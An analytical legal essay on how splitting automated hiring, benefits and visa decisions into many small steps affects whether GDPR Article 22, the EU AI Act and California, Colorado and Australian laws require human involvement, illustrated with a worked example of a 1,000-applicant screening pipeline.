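Under California's health insurance law, a doctor must make any refusal of care on medical grounds, however many steps the insurer's software goes through, so dividing the process doesn't remove the requirement. The Court of Justice in *SCHUFA* came closer to rejecting additivity, the idea that the significance of each step adds up to the significance of the whole decision. It treated a score as having the full effect of the loan refusal that usually followed.

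Some acts, such as amputating a leg, can't be divided into harmless steps. An employer can't fully divide the rejection of a job applicant either, but it can come close. If ten checks each take 9 points off the applicant's score of 100, she ends up with 10 points and no chance of the job, though no single check was a rejection.

### Effects that do not add up

Suppose each of the employer's five screens removes 15 per cent of the applicants who reach it. The screens remove 150, 128, 108, 92 and 78 people in turn, for a total of 556 of the original 1,000 before any human looks at a file. A rule requiring a human for any screen that removes at least 20 per cent of applicants would cover none of the five.

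These percentages compound because each screen removes 15 per cent of the applicants who remain. Together, the five screens remove about 56 per cent of the applicants, not 75 per cent. The employer could still reduce 1,000 applicants to ten while staying below the threshold by using 29 screens that each removed 14.7 per cent.

The screens also limit whom the manager can choose. Even if she reads every remaining file carefully and has full authority over the result, she cannot hire any of the 556 applicants they removed. If the screens tested for things unrelated to the job, the best applicant would more likely be among the people removed than among those left, and she could not tell this from the files in front of her.

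Two screens can remove similar numbers of people but keep different people from reaching a human. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, tested two ways of screening 600 constructed pairs of CVs and jobs. In one, a language model judged each pair in a single call. In the other, two software agents, one for the employer and one for the candidate, exchanged evidence before deciding. Using agents instead of a single call raised the share of applications that advanced from 33.3 to 39.3 per cent with GPT-5.5, and from 34.0 to 35.5 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7. But the agents also rejected some applications that the single call had advanced, and no pass mark for the single call reproduced the agents' consistent choices. Because the pairs were artificial, the experiment does not show which procedure finds better employees.

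When an applicant would fail two screens, the one that runs first gets all the credit for rejecting her. Suppose 200 applicants lack a degree, 200 have a gap in their employment, and 100 of these people have both problems. A degree screen and a gap screen together reject 300 people, but there are several ways to measure what each contributes:

| Measure | Degree screen | Gap screen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
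| Rejections if only this screen ran | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Rejections if the degree screen runs first | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Rejections if the gap screen runs first | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Rejections avoided by dropping only this screen | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If a rule required human review of any screen that removed at least 150 applicants, the employer would need a reviewer for whichever screen ran first and could leave the other to software. The employer could move the reviewer to the other screen by swapping the order, without changing either test.

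The last row of the table comes from asking what would have happened without the screen, which is how lawyers usually test for a cause. For the 100 people with both problems, removing just one screen would have changed nothing, because the other was enough to stop them. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Neither screen seems to have mattered on its own, although only the screens kept these applicants from the manager. The same puzzle arises in law when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it together. Many American courts hold whoever started either fire responsible.

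Another method, named after Lloyd Shapley, averages each screen's rejections over the possible orders. Each screen would then account for 150 rejections, which add up to the correct total of 300. But shares that always add up to the total satisfy the premise of additive effects, so the employer could divide the degree screen into narrower screens until each share fell below the threshold. It would be safer for applicants to count a screen as rejecting everyone who would fail it, as in the first row. That counts 100 people twice and requires the employer to run both screens on everyone, but neither the order of the screens nor their overlap can then lower a screen's count. It still would not stop the employer from dividing one screen into several.

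Some steps interact in ways that counting rejections would miss. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose the company is equally likely to hire two equally good applicants, but puts one on a team of stars and the other on a team of beginners. It applies the same promotion rule to both, but only the one on the team of beginners is likely to be promoted. The paper shows that even a two-stage process can be arbitrarily unfair in this way, and that a naive audit will not uncover the unfairness.

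### Five complications for Article 22

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale describe five complications in applying Article 22 of the GDPR to a process with several stages, some automated and some human.

A process can have enough human input overall even though some people's cases get none. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, gives two examples of selective automation from migration law. Under the EU's ETIAS regulation, on travel authorisations for visitors who do not need a visa, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks find nothing, and officials handle the remaining applications. Norway's immigration directorate fully automated family immigration and citizenship cases only when the application was granted. Binns and Veale read Article 22 as covering favourable and unfavourable outcomes alike, since the parallel rule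 for law enforcement mentions "adverse" effects and Article 22 does not. On their reading, automating only favourable outcomes does not avoid the article, though it may seem safer. The employer in the hiring example automates the unfavourable outcome. A regulator who watched the manager study ten files might conclude that a human makes the hiring decisions, although the system rejected the other 990 applicants before she saw them.

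It is also unclear where in the process the decision is made, and Binns and Veale found no easy answer in case law or official guidance. Davis and Schwemer mention a bank that stops a payment after software has monitored the account for money laundering. Stopping the payment may be a separate decision from the monitoring that led to it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) divides recruitment into parsing, representation learning (turning text into numbers that software can compare), scoring, shortlisting and a final decision, which it leaves to human recruiters. Hiring is often described this way, but calling only the last stage a "decision" assumes that the decision is made at the stage where the human is involved.

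The choice between potential and realised effects matters even more when there are several screens. The five screens produce 556 significant decisions if only realised effects count, but about 3,700 if potential effects do. If potential effects count, then an employer who adds screens increases its duties.

Article 22 is harder to apply when automated screens remove applicants before a manager chooses, because the manager may still have real discretion over those who remain. If "the decision" is the manager's choice, it is not solely automated, however many applicants the screens removed first.

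Binns and Veale's remaining complication is that focusing on the final step distracts from earlier ones, including those that rule nobody out. In a 2022 review of the article for the online journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt mentions software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. Staff may use the estimate when they decide about insurance, housing or credit. On the reading she criticises, Article 22 does not apply because a human makes the final decision. The rest of the GDPR still applies to the processing of the customer's personal data, but Hildebrandt points out that the patterns behind such estimates are often not personal data, because they describe a group.

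Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators will struggle to find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent for many realistic processes. The hiring example supports this. Counting potential effects protects applicants at every screening step, but could require human involvement in thousands of harmless checks. Treating the manager's choice as the only decision is clear, but it leaves out almost all applicants because they are rejected before that stage.

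Later writers have considered the process as a whole. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) reads *SCHUFA* that way, although Palmiotto warns that the case was unusually clear-cut because the evidence showed that the bank lacked discretion. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues that a sequence of automated steps can trigger the article if their combined effect on someone's livelihood, credit or benefits is large enough. Mike also argues that not being selected in a single transaction is not significant, but that the effect of software can be significant if it lowers someone's standing and so affects her future opportunities. If courts applied this distinction to hiring, the employer might argue that each applicant had been turned down for only one job.

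### The visa-streaming tool

From 2015 to 2020, the UK's Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. Caseworkers gave applicants at the higher levels more scrutiny. The immigration minister, Caroline Nokes (2019), told Parliament that the tool was "used only to allocate applications, not to decide them".

Her defence had some force. The UK had granted more than 2.3 million visitor visas in a year, so someone or something had to distribute the work. Unlike the employer's screens, the tool did not eliminate any applicants. A caseworker could still grant a visa to someone it had placed in the highest risk group.

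But allocation can change the results even if a caseworker decides every application properly. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 in each group have a flaw in their papers that justifies refusal. The tool sends the first group for close scrutiny, which finds 90 per cent of the flaws, and the second for a quick check, which finds 30 per cent. Caseworkers refuse 90 people from the first country and 30 from the second. Every refusal is correct, yet applicants from the first country are three times as likely to be refused. If the Home Office then fed the refusal rates back into the tool, they would seem to confirm that the first country was riskier.

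The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, represented by the legal non-profit Foxglove, challenged the tool in court as discriminatory and irrational. Digital Freedom Fund (2020) suggests that prejudice in the system might have influenced the caseworkers. Government lawyers wrote on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). No court therefore ruled on whether allocating an application could amount to deciding it. Earlier that year, the Dutch court in the SyRI case had accepted that a risk report alone significantly affected a person, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts. That reasoning would at least have weakened the Home Office's defence.

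The Home Office later introduced another routing system. In an answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024), the minister Seema Malhotra said that neither the old tool nor the new one used artificial intelligence. A law that regulated only AI would therefore not have covered either, a gap that Hildebrandt had warned about. Privacy International has complained to the UK's data protection regulator about two other Home Office tools, which make recommendations in immigration enforcement. The Home Office could again reply that an official decides, which would raise the same question.

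### Small steps over time

Steps can also be spread over months or years, so people may not notice that they belong together. Ullmann-Margalit calls the personal version of this "drifting". A student takes a temporary job in an unfamiliar town, extends the contract twice and moves in with a colleague. Ten years later she has a career, a home and a family that she never compared with any alternative.

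An employer can also automate a decision gradually. At first the manager reads all 1,000 files in the order that the software suggests. In a busy month she stops after 200, and later after 50. The following year, the personnel department switches on automatic rejection letters for everyone below tenth place. Each change saves time and looks small compared with the previous arrangement, so the software ends up rejecting 990 of 1,000 applicants without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

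In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and the man can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he can stay where he is or be paid $10,000 to move up one setting, but he can never move down. Every step seems worth taking, because he is paid for an increase he doesn't notice. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million, but he is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

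Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step would look attractive when he got there. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in 1997 that the steps could not all be harmless. If the man tried neighbouring settings often enough, his average pain reports would differ for at least one pair. On both views, he goes wrong if he compares each setting only with the one before it.

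In Quinn's example a human approves every step, so even a threshold of zero would not have saved the self-torturer. An official who approved each of the ten €90 cuts might make the same mistake if she compared each new payment only with the last. She would need to see what the claimant received before the first cut, or set a minimum payment beforehand. A comparison with the starting level would also help the courier whose work offers fell by a tenth each week. The claimant and the courier get nothing in return for their losses, while the organisations that impose them save money and so have even less reason to stop than the self-torturer had.

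### Dividing for efficiency and dividing to avoid a rule

Most organisations divide their processes for ordinary reasons, such as saving money. Suppose it costs an employer €0.10 to check an applicant's licence and €10 to mark a work sample. Marking samples from all 1,000 applicants costs €10,000. If the licence check runs first and rules out 150 of them, the employer spends €8,600 in total and saves €1,400. An employer can end up with five screens in this way without thinking about a legal threshold.

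An employer can treat applicants unfairly without intending to. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows that stages which each meet a standard of fairness may not make a fair process when combined. One way this can happen is through compounding. If qualified women pass each of five screens at 95 per cent of the rate of qualified men, they pass all five at only 77 per cent of the men's rate. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 80 per cent as a sign of discrimination, but a regulator using that threshold would miss the problem if it tested each screen separately.

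An organisation that divides a process to avoid a rule deserves more blame than one that divides it for other reasons, and there can be evidence of its motive. The effect of each step may be just below the threshold, such as €90 when the limit is €100. The organisation may have split the step soon after the rule came into force. The steps may also use the same data, run within the same second and serve no purpose separately. The licence check does serve a separate purpose, because it saves €1,400.

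None of these signs proves a bad motive. An agency might phase in a benefit cut to give the claimant time to adjust, and she may well prefer that. She loses €900 a year whatever the agency's motive, so it seems sensible to let the motive affect the penalty, but not whether a human has to look at the case.

### One signature for thousands of choices

If a legislator tries to prevent splitting by counting the whole process as one decision that one human must sign for, that signature can cover too much. An executive who signs a document called "Recruitment procedure" approves five pass marks, the order of the screens, the weights in the ranking and the cut-off below the tenth name. If the employer fills 50 similar vacancies that year, the one signature covers 49,500 rejections.

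A cut-off score is easy to overlook in such a document because it is only a number. Suppose 12 applicants for each vacancy score exactly 60 on the third screen's test. Raising the pass mark to 61 would remove 600 people over the year. The executive may have spent an afternoon choosing the software supplier without considering the pass mark.

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set A-level grades in 2020, after the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. The model lowered about 39 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed. Officials had consulted the public and approved the model beforehand, so humans had taken part, but they did not consider any particular pupil's work when they approved it. The government abandoned the results within days.

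Treating a whole process as one decision can hide human choices as well as automated ones. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits recruitment at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, and describes seven stages. An analyst chooses keywords, a platform searches its candidates and filters the results, and the analyst selects a shortlist for the employer. The agency keeps no record of why she chose those keywords or left someone off the list. If the whole process counted as one decision, her part in it would easily satisfy a rule requiring human involvement, even though nobody could later check whether a badly chosen keyword had excluded most of the suitable people.

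Larger units are sometimes unavoidable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says humans cannot approve every step in a software agent's long chain of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points and review in batches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that too many approval requests can make reviewers respond by reflex.

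Approving cases as a batch makes sense when they are alike in the respects that matter. A recruiter can reasonably approve 50 rejections together if all 50 people lack a licence that the law requires and she has checked that the software reads licences correctly. She can't reasonably do the same for 50 people with low scores for "motivation", because each low score may have a different explanation. The pass mark for motivation needs its own approval, and whoever approves it should see how many applicants each possible mark would exclude.

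## When preparatory work by a machine counts as deciding

Organisations rarely leave a decision entirely to software. Usually the software parses, scores or sorts, and a person does something afterwards. Requiring people to redo all of that work would make the software pointless, but regulating only the final step would let employers keep using software to reject applicants whose files nobody had read. Legislators have tried two approaches between these extremes. The EU's AI Act exempts software that performs certain minor tasks, while California, Colorado and Australia apply different tests of how much the software's output had to do with the decision.

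### Minor tasks under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists eight areas in which a system can be high-risk, including education, law enforcement and employment. The employment section covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, called the provider, has to manage the system's risks and build it so that people can oversee it. The Act does not reserve any hiring decision for a human. Its duties depend on the product's intended purpose, so the provider has to classify the system before it is used on any applicants.

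Plenty of software used in hiring only files documents or sends emails. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
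- perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The exemption has an override. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its task.

The most detailed explanation of these conditions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on them closed in July, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, so the examples below could still change.

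| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Confirming a professional licence in an official register, with any problem going to staff | Scoring or ranking files, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
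| Preparatory task | Showing an official the legal provisions relevant to benefits claims | Recommending what to do with a particular claim |

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026). The original date was 2 August 2026. According to Legal 500, the Act will cover a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using screening software from 2026 as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

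### What makes a task minor

The licence check in the table and the employer's first screen both look for a licence, but they lead to different results when the software doesn't find one. In the example from *Employment*, a page of the European Commission's AI Act help desk, the software reports "not confirmed" and someone in the personnel or legal department follows up. The employer's screen sends a rejection. The comparison with the register is identical, so the exemption must depend on what follows from the result as well as on the task.

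A provider may sell a harmless checking tool to an employer who then connects it to the rejection letters. According to the European Commission, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations under the Act. The employer would then be responsible for a product it had bought. A provider that excludes high-risk uses in its terms of service still has these obligations if its advertising encourages those uses.

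Recital 53 of the Act gives indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples of preparatory work. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission takes "preparatory" to mean done before the assessment begins, and says the decisive factor is the task's role in the process and its proximity to the final human decision. Proximity is a poor guide in the hiring example, because the first screen is the step furthest from the manager but still ends the application of everyone who fails it. The guidelines' chapter on employment avoids this problem by treating any analysis that affects access to later stages as filtering. That is a better test, and the final version could drop proximity without losing anything.

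The guidelines also distinguish general information from information about the case. Software that shows an official the relevant law can be preparatory, but software that evaluates the claim she is handling cannot, even if she is free to disagree with it. This is close to Bygrave's idea that deciding involves taking a stance towards a person.

Search software can influence a decision through what it leaves out and how it ranks the results. The Commission exempts software that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. (Its page calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the point about preparatory tasks, apparently by mistake. Either condition is enough for the exemption.) If a recruiter searches for "nurse" and the database ranks 300 CVs by how well they fit the vacancy, she will probably start at the top and stop long before the end. In a similar example about visa files,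 the Commission allows the exemption only if the software does not filter out or hide documents or rank them in a way that evaluates them. A CV database could meet that condition if it sorted CVs by date, but not if it sorted them by suitability.

A mistake in a minor task can also be serious. Recital 53 gives detecting duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task. If two applicants have the same name and similar careers, the software might delete one of them as a duplicate, which would harm her as much as being rejected by a screening system. The guidelines rule out a separate assessment of how risky an exempt system is, so the provider need not check how often this happens. But they interpret the conditions for exemption narrowly and require that the system not materially influence the outcome. A provider could respect both limits by having the software flag suspected duplicates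 for a person to check.

By contrast, the Commission considers some tasks high-risk even though they seem remote from any applicant. A system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt. If the system chooses the qualifications itself, the Commission considers it high-risk, because the requirements affect who can succeed. The same reasoning applies to targeted job advertisements, because people who don't see the advertisement don't apply, and the employer has no record of them.

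### Profiling, human involvement and combined systems

Most software that assesses applicants profiles them, because it evaluates characteristics such as their reliability or their performance at work. Most hiring cases therefore fall under the profiling override, and the four conditions need not be considered. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without judging them or predicting anything about them. A screen that checks only whether an applicant has a degree may therefore not be profiling, but it would still be hard to exempt because it filters applications.

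The profiling override also protects people other than applicants. The Commission describes software that looks for departures from an employer's usual recruitment decisions while evaluating the recruiters who conducted the interviews. This software might otherwise qualify for the pattern-detection exemption, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. Software that audits anonymised past decisions can do similar work and keep the exemption.

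Human involvement counts for much less under the Commission's guidelines than under Article 22 of the GDPR, where it can exempt a decision from the rule. A provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to take part, such as by adding an "approve" button. The person's role matters only as evidence of what the software does, for instance that it just prepares files. One of the Commission's examples, a tool that ranks the "top 5 candidates", is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. The disadvantage is that an employer whose recruiters review each file carefully is treated no more leniently than one whose recruiters accept every score.

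The exemption would be easy to exploit if a provider could split a ranking tool into ten small components and call each one procedural. The draft prevents this by treating components as a single system when their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Software that parses CVs, for example, clearly performs a narrow task on its own, since it turns documents into structured data. But when it feeds the five screens, it is part of a system that rejects people, and if it misreads foreign degrees, the second screen will reject their holders. The draft will be harder to apply if the employer buys its screens from five suppliers, because each supplier classifies its own product and may know nothing about the other four.

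The Act is also limited to AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output, and the Commission acknowledges that some automated decision-making systems fall outside that definition. A screen that applies a rule that a person wrote, such as "reject anyone without a degree", may well be one of them. The applicant would be rejected just as automatically, but she would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not depend on whether the software is an AI system.

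Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, where employers and journalists can find it, and the authorities can fine a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Self-assessment is cheap and spares the authorities from examining every program that schedules interviews. But a provider saves money by classifying its system's role as minor, and the applicants with the best evidence against that classification usually do not know which software handled their files.

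### Four wordings of influence

An influence test depends on how the output affected the decision, so it doesn't need a list of tasks. The Court of Justice used such a test in *SCHUFA* when it asked whether a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score. Legislators elsewhere have used other wording and attached very different duties to it.

California's privacy rules have the narrowest trigger of the four. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote them for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. The rules define substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, which seems narrower than the word "substantially" suggests. They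 count someone as involved only if she understands the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The rules therefore still apply if a person approves the output without looking at it, but not if she gives it great weight after a proper review. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that serves as a key factor, but the agency removed those words before adopting the rules.

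Businesses covered by the rules must give people notice and, on request, explain how they used the technology. People can also opt out, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the business lets people appeal to a human reviewer. Another applies in hiring if the employer uses the technology only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The rules therefore do not guarantee applicants human review at any stage.

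SB 947, which California's governor signed on 30 September 2026, is the only one of the four that requires human involvement before the decision takes effect. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. The statute does not define "primarily relies", according to the National Law Review. If the human cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. Besides this influence test, the law has a small list of exempt tools, which covers calculators, databases and spam filters.

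The bill became weaker before the governor signed it. In an early version, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, an employer that used an output merely "to assist" in a decision had to order an independent investigation by a human. A later analysis describes a version that required the investigation only where the employer primarily relied on the output. The signed law requires corroboration, and the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a faulty scanner misses a third of the parcels that a warehouse worker packs, and software recommends dismissing her for being slow. A manager who checks the recommendation against the scanner's log will find that the two agree. The law also lets the manager consult supervisors' evaluations or interview witnesses, which might reveal the fault, but it does not seem to require either.

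SB 947 partly makes up for this. Once it is established that an employer used an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules, so the worker does not need to know what the manager was thinking.

Colorado's SB 26-189, enacted on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when automated technology was used to "materially influence" a consequential decision about matters such as employment, housing or credit. A person who suffers an adverse outcome can then ask for a human to review and reconsider it, as far as is commercially reasonable. The state's Department of Law proposed detailed rules on 11 August 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, an employer would have 30 days to tell an applicant about an adverse outcome and 45 days after her request to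 complete the review. She might learn the result two and a half months after her rejection, when someone else had the job. The draft requires the employer to suspend the outcome during the review where possible, but with one vacancy and 990 rejected applicants, that may mean not hiring anyone.

The draft Colorado rules also clarify what "commercially reasonable" means. The employer would have to prove that a review was unreasonable, based on the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of looking at more evidence and the cost. These are nearly the same factors as in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, applied case by case. The rules would presume that review is reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The notice of the outcome would have to describe the relative roles of the software and the human reviewers, which would give applicants some evidence of how much each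 influenced the decision that they could not otherwise obtain.

Australia's Privacy Act imposes the weakest duty but applies it to the widest range of cases. From 10 December 2026, the duty will apply where an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making" one, if the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. "Computer program" includes simple filters that would not count as AI. The words "substantially and directly related" describe the program's place in the process, so the duty can apply even if a manager receives a score and disagrees with it. The organisation only has to describe the kinds of information and decisions involved in its privacy policy. It does not have to tell an applicant that a program rejected her, or give her a chance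 to speak to anyone.

It makes sense that the duty that is easiest to meet covers the most cases. An organisation can add a paragraph to its privacy policy once, whereas a human has to corroborate each dismissal separately. But people learn least about their own cases from the broadest of these rules.

### What "influence" could mean

All of these wordings leave unclear what an output must do to count as an influence. Suppose the employer fills 50 vacancies in a year, and the manager sees ten ranked applicants for each. She picks the top-ranked applicant 45 times. As an experiment, an equally experienced colleague gets the same files in random order without the ranks. He picks the same applicant for 38 of the vacancies.

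If an output influences a decision only when the result would have been different without it, the order of the ten names may have influenced the decisions in the 12 vacancies where the colleague chose someone else. If an output influences decisions when the reviewer nearly always follows it, the order influenced her decisions in general, because she followed it 90 per cent of the time. If fixing the options is enough, the software influenced all 50 choices, because it chose the ten people from whom the manager could pick.

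Asking whether the decision would have been different without the machine's output comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "influence", and probably fits "materially influence" best. The guidelines to the AI Act similarly describe a material influence as one that affects the substance of a decision and thereby its outcome. Under this test, agreement with accurate software is not enough to show influence. If a careful doctor and a good diagnostic program agree about 98 per cent of patients, the doctor may still be using her own judgement. But the test is hard to apply because nobody observes what would have happened without the output. A rejected applicant cannot rerun the process, and an employer will seldom pay a colleague to repeat the manager's work without it.

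Sometimes there may be no answer to what a person would have thought without the machine. Baum and Laux distinguish people who work beside a machine from people who think through it. A radiologist who looks at the scan and the patient's history after software has flagged an abnormality still has a judgement of her own. A surgeon who sees the inside of a body only through a digital overlay could not have formed the same judgement without it. A manager who gets a "competence profile" instead of a CV is more like the surgeon. Asking what she would have thought without the profile means imagining her reading the CV, which is a different procedure.

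How often reviewers follow an output is much easier to measure, because the employer's records contain both the recommendations and the results. The Court in *SCHUFA* relied on this kind of evidence, and so does the European Commission in several examples. In one, a ride-hailing platform offers human oversight of drivers' pay, but appeals rarely change anything. However, agreement can have explanations other than the output's influence, and measuring agreement can also miss influence altogether. An official who distrusted her software so much that she refused everyone it recommended would never follow it, yet it would determine every result. Such officials are probably rare, but people do resist recommendations, so a low rate of agreement is weaker evidence of independent judgment than it seems.

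A rate is also weak evidence about any individual case. If a manager departs from the software's recommendation in 10 of 200 cases, she may have thought carefully about all 200 or only about the 10. A regulator can accept that uncertainty when deciding whether to inspect the employer, but a court deciding whether the software influenced one applicant's rejection needs to know more, such as how long the manager had the file open and whether she read anything apart from the score.

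Asking whether the output fixed the options shows when software has ruled some out, which the other two questions can miss. The manager might ignore the ranks completely and still never meet 990 of the applicants. Because almost every tool narrows what people see, a reasonable limit is to treat the options as fixed only if the person couldn't realistically go beyond what the software showed her. The top ten is a suggestion if the manager can open the eleventh file and sometimes does, but not if the eleventh applicant has already received a rejection letter. This question works badly for dismissals, since the manager always has the option of keeping the worker, even if the software may recommend dismissal so persuasively that she never does.

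"Primarily" raises a separate problem because it assumes that influence can be divided into shares and the largest identified. Suppose a manager dismisses a worker only when the software gives him a low score and his supervisor complains about him. Neither alone would have been enough, so neither is the larger cause. A mandatory sign-off doesn't settle which influence is larger either. It is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the software may still determine what the person signs. SB 947 would have little effect if a manager who has never refused a recommendation could prove that she did not "primarily" rely on it by pointing out that her signature was required.

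No single reading works everywhere. If software removes people before anyone sees them, fixing the options should be enough to count as deciding, without proof of what a human would have done. Where a person reviews each case, a high rate of agreement with the software could create a presumption of influence, which the organisation could rebut with a comparison like the one between the manager and her colleague. The organisation should bear this burden because it has the records and can run the experiment. SB 947 places a similar burden on employers but doesn't specify what evidence would meet it.

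### When several outputs settle a case together

All three readings become less reliable when several outputs contribute to one result. Suppose a warehouse employs 1,000 people and buys three programs, which score speed, attendance and customer complaints. Managers dismiss anyone with a low score on at least two of them and consider nothing else. Of the 1,000 workers, 600 have no low score and 300 have exactly one, split evenly between the programs. Another 30 have exactly two, with ten for each possible pair, and 70 have all three. The managers dismiss the 100 workers with two or three low scores.

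For the 70 workers with three low scores, no single program made a difference, because the other two would have been enough. The same overdetermination occurs when an applicant would fail two screens. If a court examined each program separately, it would find an influence in only 30 of the 100 dismissals, and the workers with the most low scores would have no claim.

The rate of agreement misleads in a different way. Each program gives 190 workers a low score: 100 with no other low score, 20 with one other and 70 with two others. The managers dismiss 90 of them, or 47 per cent. They apply the combined rule in every case, but a regulator who checked the programs one at a time would conclude that they disagreed with each program more often than not.

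The managers were free to keep everyone, so no program fixed their options either. Asking whether a machine fixed the options works better in hiring. An applicant who fails any one of the five screens never reaches the manager, so we don't need to work out which screen was responsible, only whether software had removed her before a human got involved.

SB 947 forbids relying solely on "an" automated system, so the employer might also argue that it used three programs and did not rely solely, or even primarily, on any one of them. This argument should fail because California statutes generally treat the singular as including the plural, and the law defines an automated decision system broadly enough for the combination to count as one. Accepting the argument would also leave an employer better off using three crude programs than one good one.

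The natural remedy is to consider the outputs together and ask what would have happened without any of them. For the 100 dismissed workers the answer is fairly clear, because the managers had no other reason to dismiss them. The guidelines to the AI Act take this approach when they refer to joint outputs. But considering the outputs together makes the comparison more speculative. Without any software, the hiring employer could not have handled 1,000 applications in the same way. The manager might have read the first 100 and ignored the rest, which would have left some applicants worse off than the screens did.

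A fairer comparison is with a person who has the same files and a reasonable amount of time for each, because a rule requiring a human would provide roughly that. The comparison does not settle how much time is reasonable. At ten minutes per file, 1,000 applicants would take about 167 hours, and an employer that needed that long for each vacancy might well advertise fewer vacancies openly.

### The hiring example under all five provisions

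The table shows how the provisions apply to the employer with 1,000 applicants, assuming that each law covers the employer and is in force. The entries for the AI Act follow the draft guidelines and also assume that the screens and the ranking are AI systems.

| Provision | Parsing CVs | Each of the five screens | Ranking | Manager's choice | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt alone, but covered as part of the combined system | High-risk | High-risk | Not covered, as a person makes it | A system that people can oversee |
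| California privacy rules | No | Yes | Yes, for applicants below tenth place | No, if she reviews the files properly | Notice and explanation; an opt-out with exceptions |
| California SB 947 | Does not cover hiring | Does not cover hiring | Does not cover hiring | Does not cover hiring | Nothing |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Probably only if it affects the result | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a finalist turned down partly because of her rank | Notice, and human review on request where commercially reasonable |
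| Australian Privacy Act | Perhaps, if close enough to a decision | Yes | Yes | No, though the policy must mention the ranking | A description in the privacy policy |

Parsing is the least certain case. It usually changes nothing, but if it drops an applicant's degree, she has lost the job at that step, even though the second screen sends the rejection. The Colorado law could help her more than the other laws because it lets people correct inaccurate personal data used in a decision, though she would still have to suspect that the data was wrong.

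The nine finalists the manager rejected may be better protected in Colorado than in California, even though she read all their files. Her review is enough to exempt the decision from California's privacy rules, but in Colorado a proper review before the decision does not cancel the ranking's influence. In Colorado, a finalist who came second both on the list and in the manager's opinion could ask another person to reconsider. The applicant in 400th place has the same right and a stronger reason to use it, because no person has considered her application yet.

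Four of the five provisions cover the second screen, but none requires a recruiter to read an applicant's file before the screen rejects her. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR may still require human involvement. If California extended SB 947 to hiring, the employer could no longer let the screen reject people by itself, but it could probably comply by having a recruiter look at the same database line the screen used.

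## What the human must do for the decision to count as human

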